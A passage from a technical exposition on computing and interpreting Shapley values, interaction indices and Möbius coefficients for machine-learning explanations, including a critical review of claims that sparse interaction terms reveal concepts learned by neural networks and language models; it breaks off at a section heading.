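A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions that each take one feature, such as g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃). Many people consider these models interpretable because an analyst can plot each function as a curve, whatever its shape. A GAM of order n also allows functions of up to n features.

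Bordt and von Luxburg prove that Shapley values recover the curves of an ordinary GAM. In the marginal game, adding feature i to any coalition replaces the average of gᵢ with gᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves the other terms unchanged. Every marginal contribution of i, and therefore its Shapley value, is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ. For a GAM of order n, the three efficient interaction indices recover the functions in the same way if their order is at least n.

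This holds for the marginal game even if the features are dependent, but for the conditional game the features must be independent. Otherwise, a feature's attribution can include part of a correlated feature's term.

Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result on a GAM trained on census data about travel to work. They plotted one feature's estimated Shapley values for many people against the feature's value, and the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. In a similar plot for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, the points were scattered. People with the same value of a feature had different Shapley values because the feature interacted with others.

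Such plots can reveal interactions that are not visible in a single explanation. By the efficiency property, the model's output is a constant plus the sum of its Shapley values. If each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature, the model is a GAM, so a model with interactions will show scatter in at least one plot, given enough varied inputs.

The amount of interaction in a model was a poor guide to its accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average size of the groups in the marginal decomposition, giving more weight to groups with larger effects, for four kinds of model on four data sets. The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAMs. A model full of interactions need not be hard to explain, since one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing a person the past cases behind it.

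## Computing the values when there are many features

The loan game takes eight runs of the model. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions, and a marginal game that averages across 100 people for each coalition takes more than 100 million runs. With 100 features, the number of coalitions has 31 digits. Software therefore either uses the structure of a particular kind of model or estimates the values from a sample of coalitions.

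### When exact values are feasible

One can sometimes compute a Shapley value without computing every v(S). In the marginal game with independent features, suppose each feature independently keeps its value from the instance with probability t and otherwise takes a random value. The model's expected output is then the multilinear extension at (t, …, t), a polynomial in t. The difference between the expected output with feature i always present and with it always absent is the extension's partial derivative with respect to i's coordinate. Integrating this derivative over t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of i. The derivative has degree at most n − 1 in t, so computing it at n values of t is enough to determine it.

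Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, used an argument of this kind to prove that, with independent features, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the model's expected output can. Both take polynomial time for linear models, decision trees and sums of trees, but are #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any such problem. The hardness result for logistic regression applies to the predicted probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so their Shapley values take one multiplication per feature.

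The Shapley values of some models are hard even to approximate. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied classifiers written as an OR of several ANDs, such as "approve if the applicant has a job and savings, or a job and a guarantor". Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the Shapley values of all such classifiers to within a small percentage, or even decide which of two features has the larger value. The approximation result holds even if no AND contains more than two features. Sampling can still be useful because it controls the absolute error. An estimate off by 0.01 is good enough for a value of 0.3, but not for a value of 0.0001 or for ranking two features that are nearly tied.

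The difficulty of computing Shapley values depends as much on the value function as on the model. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that if the game is conditional and the probabilities come directly from the rows of a data set, the computation is #P-hard even for models that simply return one of their features. Baseline and marginal values are often easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that they take polynomial time for various models even when the features follow a hidden Markov model, a standard description of dependent sequences. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) adds a result for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Exact computation is efficient for these networks if the width and the number of connections per neuron stay below fixed limits, however large the network is otherwise.

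### Why TreeSHAP works

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each path of results ends in a leaf with a number. The loan score fits in a tree with five leaves, because the missed payment affects the score only when the two earlier tests both give yes.

With a fixed baseline, a coalition reaches a given leaf if it contains certain features and lacks certain others. Let R be the features that must be present, L those that must be absent, and r and ℓ their numbers. A leaf with output c is then a game worth c when a coalition contains all of R and none of L, and 0 otherwise. A member of R contributes c if it joins after the rest of R and before all of L. A member of L contributes −c if it joins after all of R and before the rest of L. Counting orders gives their Shapley values:

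- each feature in R: c · (r − 1)! ℓ! / (r + ℓ)!
- each feature in L: −c · r! (ℓ − 1)! / (r + ℓ)!

All other features get zero. The values for the whole tree are the sums over its leaves.

| Leaf | Output | Job | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no job, no savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| savings, no job | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| job, no savings | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| job, savings, no missed payment | 7 | 7/6 | 7/6 | −7/3 |
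| all three | 4 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **2** | **−1** |

The computing time depends on the number of leaves and the length of the paths, so a tree with 200 leaves is quick to explain even if the data have 1,000 features. Because Shapley values are additive, the method also works for forests and boosted ensembles, and averaging the results over many baselines gives the values for the marginal game. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, this version, called interventional TreeSHAP, is exact and takes time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines.

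An older version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, is meant to estimate Shapley values for the conditional game. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went down each. It is fast and deterministic, but Chen and colleagues classify it as biased because the branch proportions only roughly approximate the conditional distribution. The hardness result of Van den Broeck and colleagues implies that no small correction will make it exact unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

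### Kernel SHAP

For other models, the best-known method is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the same weighted least-squares fit as Faith-Shap, but with one number per feature and none for larger groups, so fitting to all the coalitions gives the exact Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions.

Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to a weight that depends on their size. It then uses least squares to find the attributions that best fit the sample while adding up to v(N) − v(∅). With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of a coalition of ten, and the 40 coalitions that contain or lack exactly one feature account for about 30% of the draws.

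In the loan game, all six weights are equal. Suppose the sample contains only {job}, {savings} and {job, missed payment}, worth 2, 1 and 2. The best-fitting values that add up to 4 are 2 for the job, 1.5 for savings and 0.5 for the missed payment. The missed payment now has a positive value, but an applicant who checks the sum will find nothing wrong.

With the same sample, the fit violates the symmetry and null-feature axioms. In the unanimity game of job and savings, it gives 0 to the job, 0.5 to savings and 0.5 to the missed payment. The job and savings are interchangeable but get different values, and the missed payment is a null feature but gets half the total. Efficiency still holds because it is a condition of the fit. Additivity also holds because, for a fixed set of coalitions, the least-squares solution is a linear function of the coalitions' values.

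### Sampling orders instead

One can also average each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of joining orders. This preserves more of the axioms, because any such average belongs to the Weber set and so satisfies efficiency, additivity, monotonicity and the null-player axiom. Symmetry holds only on average over repeated samples.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew separate orders for each feature. An algorithm can then use most of its runs for the features whose contributions vary most, but the estimates no longer add up to the right total. A common repair divides the gap equally among all features. Chen and colleagues note that this can only reduce the Euclidean distance between the estimated attributions and the exact ones. The repair restores efficiency but violates the null-player axiom, because it gives null features a share of the gap.

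| Estimate | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | yes | no | no | yes |
| Shared orders | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Separate orders | no | yes | no | yes |
| Separate orders, gap divided equally | yes | no | no | yes |

The last column assumes that the analyst uses the same sample for both games and for their sum.

Satisfying more axioms does not make an estimate more accurate. Chen and colleagues compared the main methods on boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP computes the exact Shapley values. With 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs every sampled coalition with its complement converged fastest. With 280 features, methods that adapt the number of samples to each feature did best. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the 280 features had little effect, so they added 100 useless features to the smallest data set and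 found that the adaptive methods slowed down least.

### Leaving out large groups

Kernel SHAP fits one number per feature. A formula with more terms could make better use of the same model runs. Michel Grabisch proposed k-additive games in 1997, in which every Möbius coefficient of a group larger than k is zero. With 20 features, this leaves 210 coefficients for k = 2 and 1,350 for k = 3. If a game is 2-additive, the values of the 210 coalitions with one or two features determine it.

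Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, built an estimator on this idea. The Choquet integral combines several scores and allows for interactions between them. When every input is 0 or 1, it equals the value of the coalition of inputs that are 1, so fitting it means fitting a k-additive game to the sampled coalitions. The method draws coalitions as Kernel SHAP does, without repeats, and returns both Shapley values and interaction indices.

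Pelegrina and colleagues tested the method on diabetes data with 10 features and wine data with 11, using a neural network and a random forest for each. They plotted the squared error against the number of coalitions over 501 simulations. With k = 3, the estimates approached the exact values faster than Kernel SHAP's and varied less. With k = 2, they were closer to the exact values than Kernel SHAP's with few coalitions, but moved away as more were added. On the wine data, the k = 3 estimates eventually moved away too, though their error stayed very low. Data sets of this size need at most 2,048 coalition values, so an analyst could compute them all, and the tests do not show how much computation the method saves with 50 features.

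The estimate gets worse as more coalitions are sampled. Pelegrina and colleagues attribute this to the inflexibility of the 2-additive formula, but the weights are also responsible. Fitting a 2-additive game to all coalitions with Kernel SHAP's weights gives Faith-Shap, and splitting each pair's number equally between its two features then gives the exact Shapley values, whatever larger interactions the original game contains. Pelegrina and colleagues instead give equal weight to every sampled coalition except the empty and the full one. This matters little in a small sample, because coalitions with high Kernel SHAP weights are more likely to be drawn, but this effect disappears once the sample includes nearly every coalition.

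Adding shoe size to the loan game as a fourth feature shows the effect. With k = 2 and all 16 coalition values, equal weights give 3.0625 for the job, 2.0625 for savings, −0.9375 for the missed payment and −0.1875 for shoe size. Kernel SHAP's weights give 3, 2, −1 and 0. Both fits stop at pairs and so omit the game's triple term, but this distorts the Shapley values only with equal weights.

### Estimating every coefficient at once

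GEM-FIX, the method Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije present in *Unlocking the Game* (2025), uses no cut-off. It estimates all 2ⁿ − 1 Möbius coefficients from a much smaller number of coalitions. Infinitely many games fit such a sample, so GEM-FIX selects one that fits well and has a small sum of squared coefficients. For example, if the sample contained only the full coalition of the loan game, each of the seven groups would get a coefficient of 4/7 of a point.

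The method avoids listing the coefficients by giving each sampled coalition S a weight α(S). The coefficient of any group is the sum of the weights of the sampled coalitions that contain it. To find the weights, the computer needs only the number of non-empty groups that each pair of sampled coalitions S and T has in common, which is 2^|S∩T| − 1. With 500 coalitions, it solves 500 linear equations, however many features there are. The Shapley value of feature i is then the sum of α(S)(2^|S| − 1)/|S| over the sampled coalitions that contain i.

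GEM-FIX had the lowest average error on small samples in tests with 500-tree random forests trained on five data sets. The other methods improved more as the sample grew. Favoring small coefficients helps when there is little evidence, much as a low cut-off does.

Mohammadi and colleagues also put six interactions in each of 120 artificial data sets, two of each order from 2 to 4, and counted how many interactions a sparse version of the method recovered.

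| Order | Planted | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 4 | 43 |
| 3 | 240 | 228 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 19 |

The sparse version missed a third of the four-way interactions. One likely reason is that it favours solutions with few non-zero α(S) rather than few non-zero Möbius coefficients. A single pairwise interaction needs three non-zero weights, one for the pair and one for each member, while a single four-way interaction needs fifteen. Most of the false positives were where planted interactions overlapped.

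### Searching for a few large coefficients

If only a few Möbius coefficients are nonzero, one can find them without estimating the rest. For example, a game with 1,000 features might consist of one term, a(T)·u_T, where T is an unknown pair. If only the first j features in some fixed order are present, the value stays at zero until j reaches the second member of T, so a binary search over j finds that member in about ten runs. A second search, with that member kept present, finds the other. Together the searches take about 20 runs, instead of a search through 499,500 pairs.

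With several terms, the search must first separate them. The analyst can divide the features into ten blocks, each present or absent as a whole. This gives a game with ten players and 1,024 coalitions, in which the Möbius coefficient of a set of blocks is the sum of a(T) over all groups T that have members in exactly those blocks. If only one coefficient in that sum is large, rerunning the game with some features always absent shows whether its group T contains any of them. The analyst can then subtract that term, divide the features differently and continue. Algorithms called sparse Möbius transforms use this general approach. They fail when too many large coefficients fall into the same sum, so they rely on the assumption that few of the model's coefficients are large.

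Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced SPEX in 2025 to search for large interactions in the inputs of language models. It looks for sparsity in the parity basis instead of the unanimity basis. The number of terms can differ greatly between the two. For example, an AND of ten features has one term in the unanimity basis and 1,024 in the parity basis. Its successor, ProxySPEX, first fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values and then reads the parity coefficients off the trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that the computation in this last step can grow as fast as 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, so in practice ProxySPEX has to discard part of what the trees contain.

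### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the game's value v(S) from the zeros and ones that mark which features are present. Thies and colleagues propose ProxySHAP, which uses boosted trees as the surrogate and calculates their interaction indices exactly, leaf by leaf, as TreeSHAP does for Shapley values. This avoids the exponential step in ProxySPEX.

The surrogate's indices still differ from the game's. Since the indices are linear, the difference is the index of the game v minus the surrogate, which ProxySHAP can estimate from the same sample and add. This correction makes the result exact once the sample includes every coalition, but it adds noise when the sample is limited. For a method that reports groups of up to k features, the bound on the variance grows like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. Thies and colleagues found that the correction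 reliably improved estimates for single features, improved those for pairs mainly in games with fewer than 30 players, and could worsen those for larger groups. Without the correction, none of the four Shapley axioms is guaranteed, because the trees may split on a null feature by accident and need not match v even at the full coalition.

In tests on 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and other leading methods, often by orders of magnitude, and it remained usable with more than 1,000 features. At that size, the exact values came from tree models, which favours a surrogate made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on smaller games from transformers and other kinds of model.

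There is less evidence on language models because no shortcut gives their exact values. Thies and colleagues enumerated coalitions only for games with at most 25 players, about the length of one sentence. For CLIP, which matches captions to images, they used 200 pairs with 60 to 72 players each and between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to the model. They had no exact interactions for comparison, so they measured how quickly CLIP's matching score changed when they inserted or deleted the parts that each explanation ranked highest. Uncorrected ProxySHAP did best on this test for its running time, and the correction made it about ten times slower without improving its results.

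Heidari and Rabusseau use a different surrogate for molecules and other graphs. TN-SHAP-G represents the table of 2ⁿ coalition values as a tensor network, a product of small tables, one for each node. The tables of neighbouring nodes share an index, and the number of values this index can take limits how strongly the two sides of an edge can depend on each other. Because the network is a multilinear extension, integrating its derivatives along the diagonal gives the network's exact Shapley values.

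For graphs with up to 20 nodes from a data set of potentially mutagenic molecules, the cosine similarity between TN-SHAP-G's values and the exact ones averaged 0.993 for single nodes and 0.969 for pairs. As few as 50 runs of the model could be enough for a similarity above 0.99. However, cosine similarity ignores scale, so attributions that were all double the exact values would still score 1. Training also takes time. In one comparison, explaining each of 20 graphs once took 198 seconds in total with TN-SHAP-G and 12 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method for graph networks. TN-SHAP-G became faster only when the user asked for dozens of explanations of the same graph.

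### Wrong estimate or wrong game?

Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if a surrogate is within ε of v(S) for every coalition S, its Shapley values are within 2ε of the exact ones. This is because each Shapley value is an average of differences between two coalition values. For the Shapley interaction index of k features, the bound is 2ᵏε. If a surrogate of the loan game were never off by more than 0.1, its Shapley values would be within 0.2 of the exact ones and its pair indices within 0.4.

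In practice, researchers measure the average fit on a sample of held-out coalitions, which can hide a large error on an important coalition. With 20 features, the coalition that lacks only feature i is one of more than a million, but it has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value of i. However, Heidari and Rabusseau found that the average fit predicted accuracy well on their graphs.

All these bounds are on the difference between an estimate and the exact value for the chosen game. Running the model more times can reduce that difference, but it can't correct a badly chosen game.

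More runs also can't recover the information that a list of n numbers leaves out. Given all eight coalition values, Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values, 3, 2 and −1, but adding the values for a job and savings still gives 5 points for an applicant who has both and scores 7.

Tests that remove or insert features mix the two kinds of error. Mohammadi and colleagues ran one on BERT, a language model, with 50 reviews from each of three data sets. They masked the words that each method ranked as least important, and the predictions changed least with GEM-FIX's rankings. This is evidence that the rankings are useful for identifying unimportant words, but it does not show that GEM-FIX's numbers were closest to the Shapley values, because exact Shapley values would not necessarily have done best on this test.

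## Whether Möbius coefficients show what a neural network has learned

Search algorithms such as SPEX assume that only a few Möbius coefficients are large. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the bolder claim that trained neural networks usually have few large coefficients, and that these represent concepts the network has learned. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) give the example of the sentence "sit down and take it easy" in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. If the group "take", "it" and "easy" has a large coefficient, they conclude that the network treats these words as a phrase meaning "calm down".

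The claim rests on four premises:

1. The coefficients reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input.
2. Only a few coefficients are large.
3. The same groups have large coefficients in other inputs of the same class, and in other networks trained for the same task.
4. The coefficients help to tell the classes apart.

The first premise holds for any function, by Möbius inversion. Even a table of random numbers has coefficients that reproduce it exactly. Ren, Li and colleagues nevertheless present exact reproduction as proof that the explanation is faithful. In their comparison with other methods, the squared error for a five-layer network trained on census data was 55.6 with Shapley values and less than 10⁻¹¹ with Möbius coefficients, but the Möbius error would also be near zero for an untrained network.

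The claim therefore depends on the other three premises. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) warn that the coefficients might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, and they test the other premises by experiment.

### How many coefficients are large?

Li and Zhang trained networks on tic-tac-toe positions, wifi signal strengths, handwritten digits, photographs of faces and 3D shapes. They counted a coefficient as large if it exceeded 5% of the largest one for the same input. Each input had about 20 to 80 large coefficients. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares and therefore 511 groups of squares, so only a small share of the coefficients were large. Still, 80 terms are a lot for a person to read.

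Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that large coefficients must be rare. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all coalitions S of m features. Their theorem has three conditions:

- For some M smaller than n, every group of more than M features has coefficient zero.
- ū(m) never falls as m increases.
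- For some p > 0, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. The network therefore keeps a reasonable share of its confidence when part of the input is missing.

Under these conditions, the number of groups of size k with a coefficient of at least τ in absolute value is at most on the order of n^(p+δ)/(τ|ηₖ|). Here ηₖ is the sum of the coefficients of all groups of size k divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it is close to zero when positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. The correction δ also depends on the coefficients.

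Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sentences and treated ten words of each as the players. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. On average, 29 to 51 of a sentence's 1,024 coefficients were large, while the theorem's bound averaged 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the second condition had more large coefficients, 43 to 80 on average, but this is still few, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

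The theorem is also weaker than its conditions suggest, because the averages ū(m) depend only on the total of the coefficients of each size. Ten features form 252 groups of five. If we add 1 to the coefficients of half of these groups and subtract 1 from the others, every average stays the same, but a game that had no nonzero coefficients of this size now has 252. The factor ηₖ keeps the theorem true, but we can find ηₖ only by measuring the coefficients.

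### An OR of ten features

Consider a game worth 1 if at least one of ten features is present and 0 otherwise. If the empty coalition were also worth 1, the alternating sum for any non-empty group S would be zero. Since it is worth 0, the term (−1)^|S| is missing from that sum, and

a(S) = (−1)^(|S|+1).

A rule that outputs 1 when at least one of ten features is present, and 0 otherwise, has a Möbius coefficient of +1 for every group with an odd number of features and −1 for every non-empty group with an even number. All 1,023 coefficients are therefore non-zero and equal in magnitude. If a network learned exactly this simple rule, it would look as complicated as possible when judged by its number of non-zero coefficients.

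Ren, Gao and colleagues list OR among the exceptions to their theorem. They write that a network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches violates the first condition. But in their tests on ten-word sentences they set M to 9, so that condition excluded only the group of all ten words. An OR of nine features, with a tenth that the model ignores, meets the condition. Its average output is 0 for the empty coalition, 0.9 for single features and 1 for all larger coalitions, so the other two conditions hold as well. This game has 511 coefficients of +1 or −1. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because δ can be large when coefficients for coalitions of different sizes have opposite signs, but it shows that the three conditions do not guarantee sparsity.

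Another exception is a network that checks whether the number of features present is odd. Ren, Gao and colleagues set this case aside because, they say, the task has no inference patterns. But this is a simple rule that can be written as a single term in the parity basis. Having few large Möbius coefficients means that a network's behaviour is easy to write as a sum of ANDs, and a network with many large coefficients could still have learned a simple rule of another kind.

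### Adding OR terms

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) addresses the OR problem by using unanimity games as AND terms and adding an OR term for each group of features. An OR term contributes its weight when at least one feature in its group is present, so the OR of ten features needs only one term.

To find the weights, they split the game into two parts,

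v_and(S) = v(S)/2 + p(S) and v_or(S) = v(S)/2 − p(S),

and write the first part in AND terms and the second in OR terms. The number p(S) can be anything, and there is one for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. A computer chooses them to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which favours solutions with few terms. Li and Zhang also allow a small error in each v(S), for example 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅), to reduce the number of terms further.

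The added freedom costs the explanation its uniqueness. A game has exactly one set of Möbius coefficients, but it can have many AND-OR descriptions, and minimising the total weight doesn't always select one. Let o₁₂ be the game worth 1 if the applicant has a job, savings or both. Then the loan game can be written in two ways:

- v = 2u₁ + u₂ + 4u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃
- v = u₁ + o₁₂ + 5u₁₂ − 3u₁₂₃

Both descriptions give the correct value for all eight coalitions. Each has four terms whose absolute weights add up to 10, the smallest possible total. In the first, savings add a point of their own, while in the second they have no term of their own and only help to earn a point that the job alone would also earn. If these terms are concepts that the model has learned, these measures don't show which set it has learned.

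The Shapley values can't be used to choose between the two descriptions of the loan game. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, show that each OR weight, like each AND weight, is divided equally among the members of its group, so both descriptions give 3, 2 and −1. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), another paper on AND-OR terms, says that the ambiguous split between AND and OR terms "usually brings in considerable uncertainty".

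The sparsity is still a real finding. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) applies the method to four image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a classifier of 3D shapes. Each input had nine or ten players. The average number of large terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. The 100 largest terms explained 99.7% of the variance of the outputs across all masked inputs. Fitting 1,024 random numbers exactly would generally take about a thousand terms, even with both kinds available, so the networks' outputs are far from arbitrary.

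However, 100 terms for 1,024 outputs is about one term for every ten outputs, and the game covers only part of the image. Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of each image classifier into 25 blocks, chose the ten with the strongest activation as players, and never masked the other 15. The terms therefore describe how the ten blocks jointly affect the output when the rest of the image is visible.

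The 2026 paper also replaces the old conditions with two new ones. The average output must rise with the number of unmasked features, and its rate of increase must change smoothly. The new bound again contains a cancellation factor that has to be measured. This factor exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues now write that AND-OR terms are "not the only possible representation" of what a network does, and that their method projects the network's patterns onto such terms. This is much weaker than claiming that the terms are the network's own concepts.

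### Do the same groups recur?

If a coefficient represents a learned concept, the same group should have a large coefficient in many inputs. Li and Zhang listed the groups that most often had large coefficients within a class. A list of 30 to 100 groups usually covered more than 60% to 80% of an input's large coefficients. For nine features, 100 groups chosen at random would cover about 20%. In the 2026 study, a list of 100 AND-OR terms covered 83.0% of the large terms for faces with eyeglasses and 68.7% for motorbikes.

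These results suggest that the networks treat similar inputs in similar ways. The players were matching parts, such as the left eye or the front wheel, so the same group of players referred to the same parts in every input. There would be no reason to expect such agreement in ordinary photographs, where the tenth patch may show a wheel in one picture and grass in the next.

The evidence across networks is more mixed. Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks for the same task and found that 50% to 95% of one network's large coefficients were also large in the other, with the highest share among the largest coefficients. The share was usually below 5% for randomly chosen groups, but that is a weak baseline. If both networks rely mainly on small groups, their lists will overlap more than random lists do, even if the networks are alike only in the size of the groups they use. The measure also ignores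 whether the two coefficients have the same sign.

Ren, Li and colleagues had also compared the sizes of the coefficients. For each group they took the smaller and the larger of the two networks' absolute values, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. Two identical networks would score 1. Pairs of five-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored between 0.25 and 0.40. If the coefficients of both networks have the same total size, these scores mean that the networks share about 40% to 57% of that total. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs, raised the scores to between 0.45 and 0.63.

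Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of one data set. Terms that were large in both networks made up only 42.7% of the total positive weight in one network and 31.6% of the negative weight. The share usually exceeded 70% for single features but was about a third for groups of six, so the terms that recurred most reliably did not describe combinations of features.

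For the fourth premise, Li and Zhang measured how often a group's large coefficients had the same sign across inputs of one class. The average was usually above 0.8, where 1 means the sign was always the same. But the score is the share of those coefficients with the more common sign, so it can't fall below 0.5, and random signs would give an average of 0.75 for a group with large coefficients in only three inputs. The score also doesn't compare classes, so a group that raised the network's output for "eyeglasses" equally in every photograph, with or without eyeglasses, would get a 1 even though it wouldn't help tell the two kinds of photograph apart.

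The best evidence comes from tests in which Li and Zhang deliberately spoiled the training. When they gave some of the wifi data random labels, the most frequent groups covered fewer of the large coefficients, and the signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effects. In a third test, they coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, so that colour alone was enough to classify the images. Interactions between patches then made up a smaller share of the total. The coefficients reproduced the outputs of all these networks exactly, but the other measurements changed with what the networks could learn.

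The coefficients also change in a regular way during training. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point* (2024) reports two phases in a variety of networks. In the 2026 experiments, the coefficients for medium and large groups first shrank, then grew again as the network began to overfit, that is, to learn peculiarities of its training data. An engineer could treat this later growth as a warning sign of overfitting without believing that any single coefficient represents a concept.

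### Baselines that make the coefficients sparse

All these counts depend on what replaces a masked feature. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the instance (3,4). With the baseline (2,3), the only non-zero coefficient is w, for the pair. With the baseline (1,1), the constant is 2w and the coefficients are −4w for x₁, −3w for x₂ and 6w for the pair. The Shapley values change from w/2 each to −w and 0. They prove that a product of this form can produce as many as 2ᵐ terms if m of the baseline values are wrong.

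They call a baseline "wrong" if it produces more terms than necessary. They propose to learn the baseline that leaves the fewest large coefficients, on the principle that the simplest explanation is probably the true one. Counting the coefficients takes too long for images, so they adjust the baseline by gradient descent to reduce marginal contributions to small coalitions. They target small coalitions because a wrong baseline tends to split the coefficient of a large group into many coefficients of smaller groups.

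On 100 artificial functions, this method found at least 98% of the correct baseline values. But "correct" again meant the values that give the simplest description, so the test shows that the search works without showing that the principle is right. In the product above, setting either feature to its value in the baseline (2,3) makes the output zero, whatever the value of the other feature. If x₁ is an applicant's number of missed payments, this baseline treats two missed payments as if there were none on record, which a bank would be unlikely to do.

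Learned baselines also weaken the evidence for sparsity. If a researcher chooses the baseline that gives the fewest large coefficients, the sparsity is partly a result of that choice. Ren, Li and colleagues limited this effect by keeping each learned value within a tenth of a standard deviation of the feature's mean. Many of the group's other experiments used fixed baselines.

The choice of output matters just as much. Zhang's group usually explains the log-odds of the correct answer. Suppose a network's log-odds equal the number of features present, out of ten. Then ten coefficients are non-zero, each equal to 1, and there are no interactions. If we explain the odds instead, the coefficient of every group S is (e − 1)^|S|. All 1,023 coefficients are positive, and 638 of them exceed 5% of the largest. The network is the same in both cases, so the 638 cannot all be concepts that it has learned.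 Log-odds are a reasonable choice for a classifier, but anyone relying on the sparsity premise needs a reason to prefer them other than how few coefficients they give.

### Small changes to a prompt

A learned concept should also persist when irrelevant details of the input change. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, giving multiple-choice questions to 50 open language models. They treated the words of the question and its answer options as the players. They left the rest of the prompt unmasked and used five versions of it, which differed only in details such as capital letters and separators.

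In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" moved the term for "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the questions where such a change altered a model's answer, about half of the large terms switched sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large terms switched sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

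Qin and colleagues summarise this in a score from 0, for no change, to 2. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.268, the same as if every term had grown or shrunk by a factor of about 4.5. Terms that are large under only one version of the prompt raise the score. Scores were lower for larger models, models with instruction training and prompts with worked examples, mainly because the terms for small groups became more stable. Terms for large groups remained unstable.

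Qin and colleagues conclude that the models' internal reasoning is unstable even when their answers are stable. The results are equally consistent with the terms being an unstable description of fairly stable behaviour. Qin and colleagues used AND-OR terms, and as the loan game shows, one game can have several equally good AND-OR descriptions. Part of the change could therefore come from the search for a sparse description. Repeating the test with ordinary Möbius coefficients, which are unique for each game, would show how much of the change comes from that search.

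Wen Shen co-wrote both the prompt study and the paper with the sparsity theorem, so the study is not an independent check on the group's work. Its results still count against the third premise, because if a model has learned "NOT lay eggs dogs" as a concept, that concept should not disappear when someone types a heading in capitals.

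## What a user can infer from Shapley values

The Möbius coefficients of a game determine the value of every coalition, but most people who ask for an explanation see only the Shapley values. For example, suppose we have three models, each with two features that can be 0 or 1, and we explain their predictions at the instance (1,1) with the baseline (0,0).

| Model | Formula | Shapley values | Output at (1,1) | Output without one feature | Drop |
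|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the two halves can't tell whether losing a feature would cost everything, nothing or half. Even the direction is uncertain. For any number c, the game

(1 − c)/2 · (u₁ + u₂) + c·u₁₂

has Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, and switching off either feature lowers its value by (1 + c)/2. The three models have c = 1, −1 and 0. With c = −3, switching off a feature raises the value by 1, although both Shapley values are positive.

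### Games with the same Shapley values

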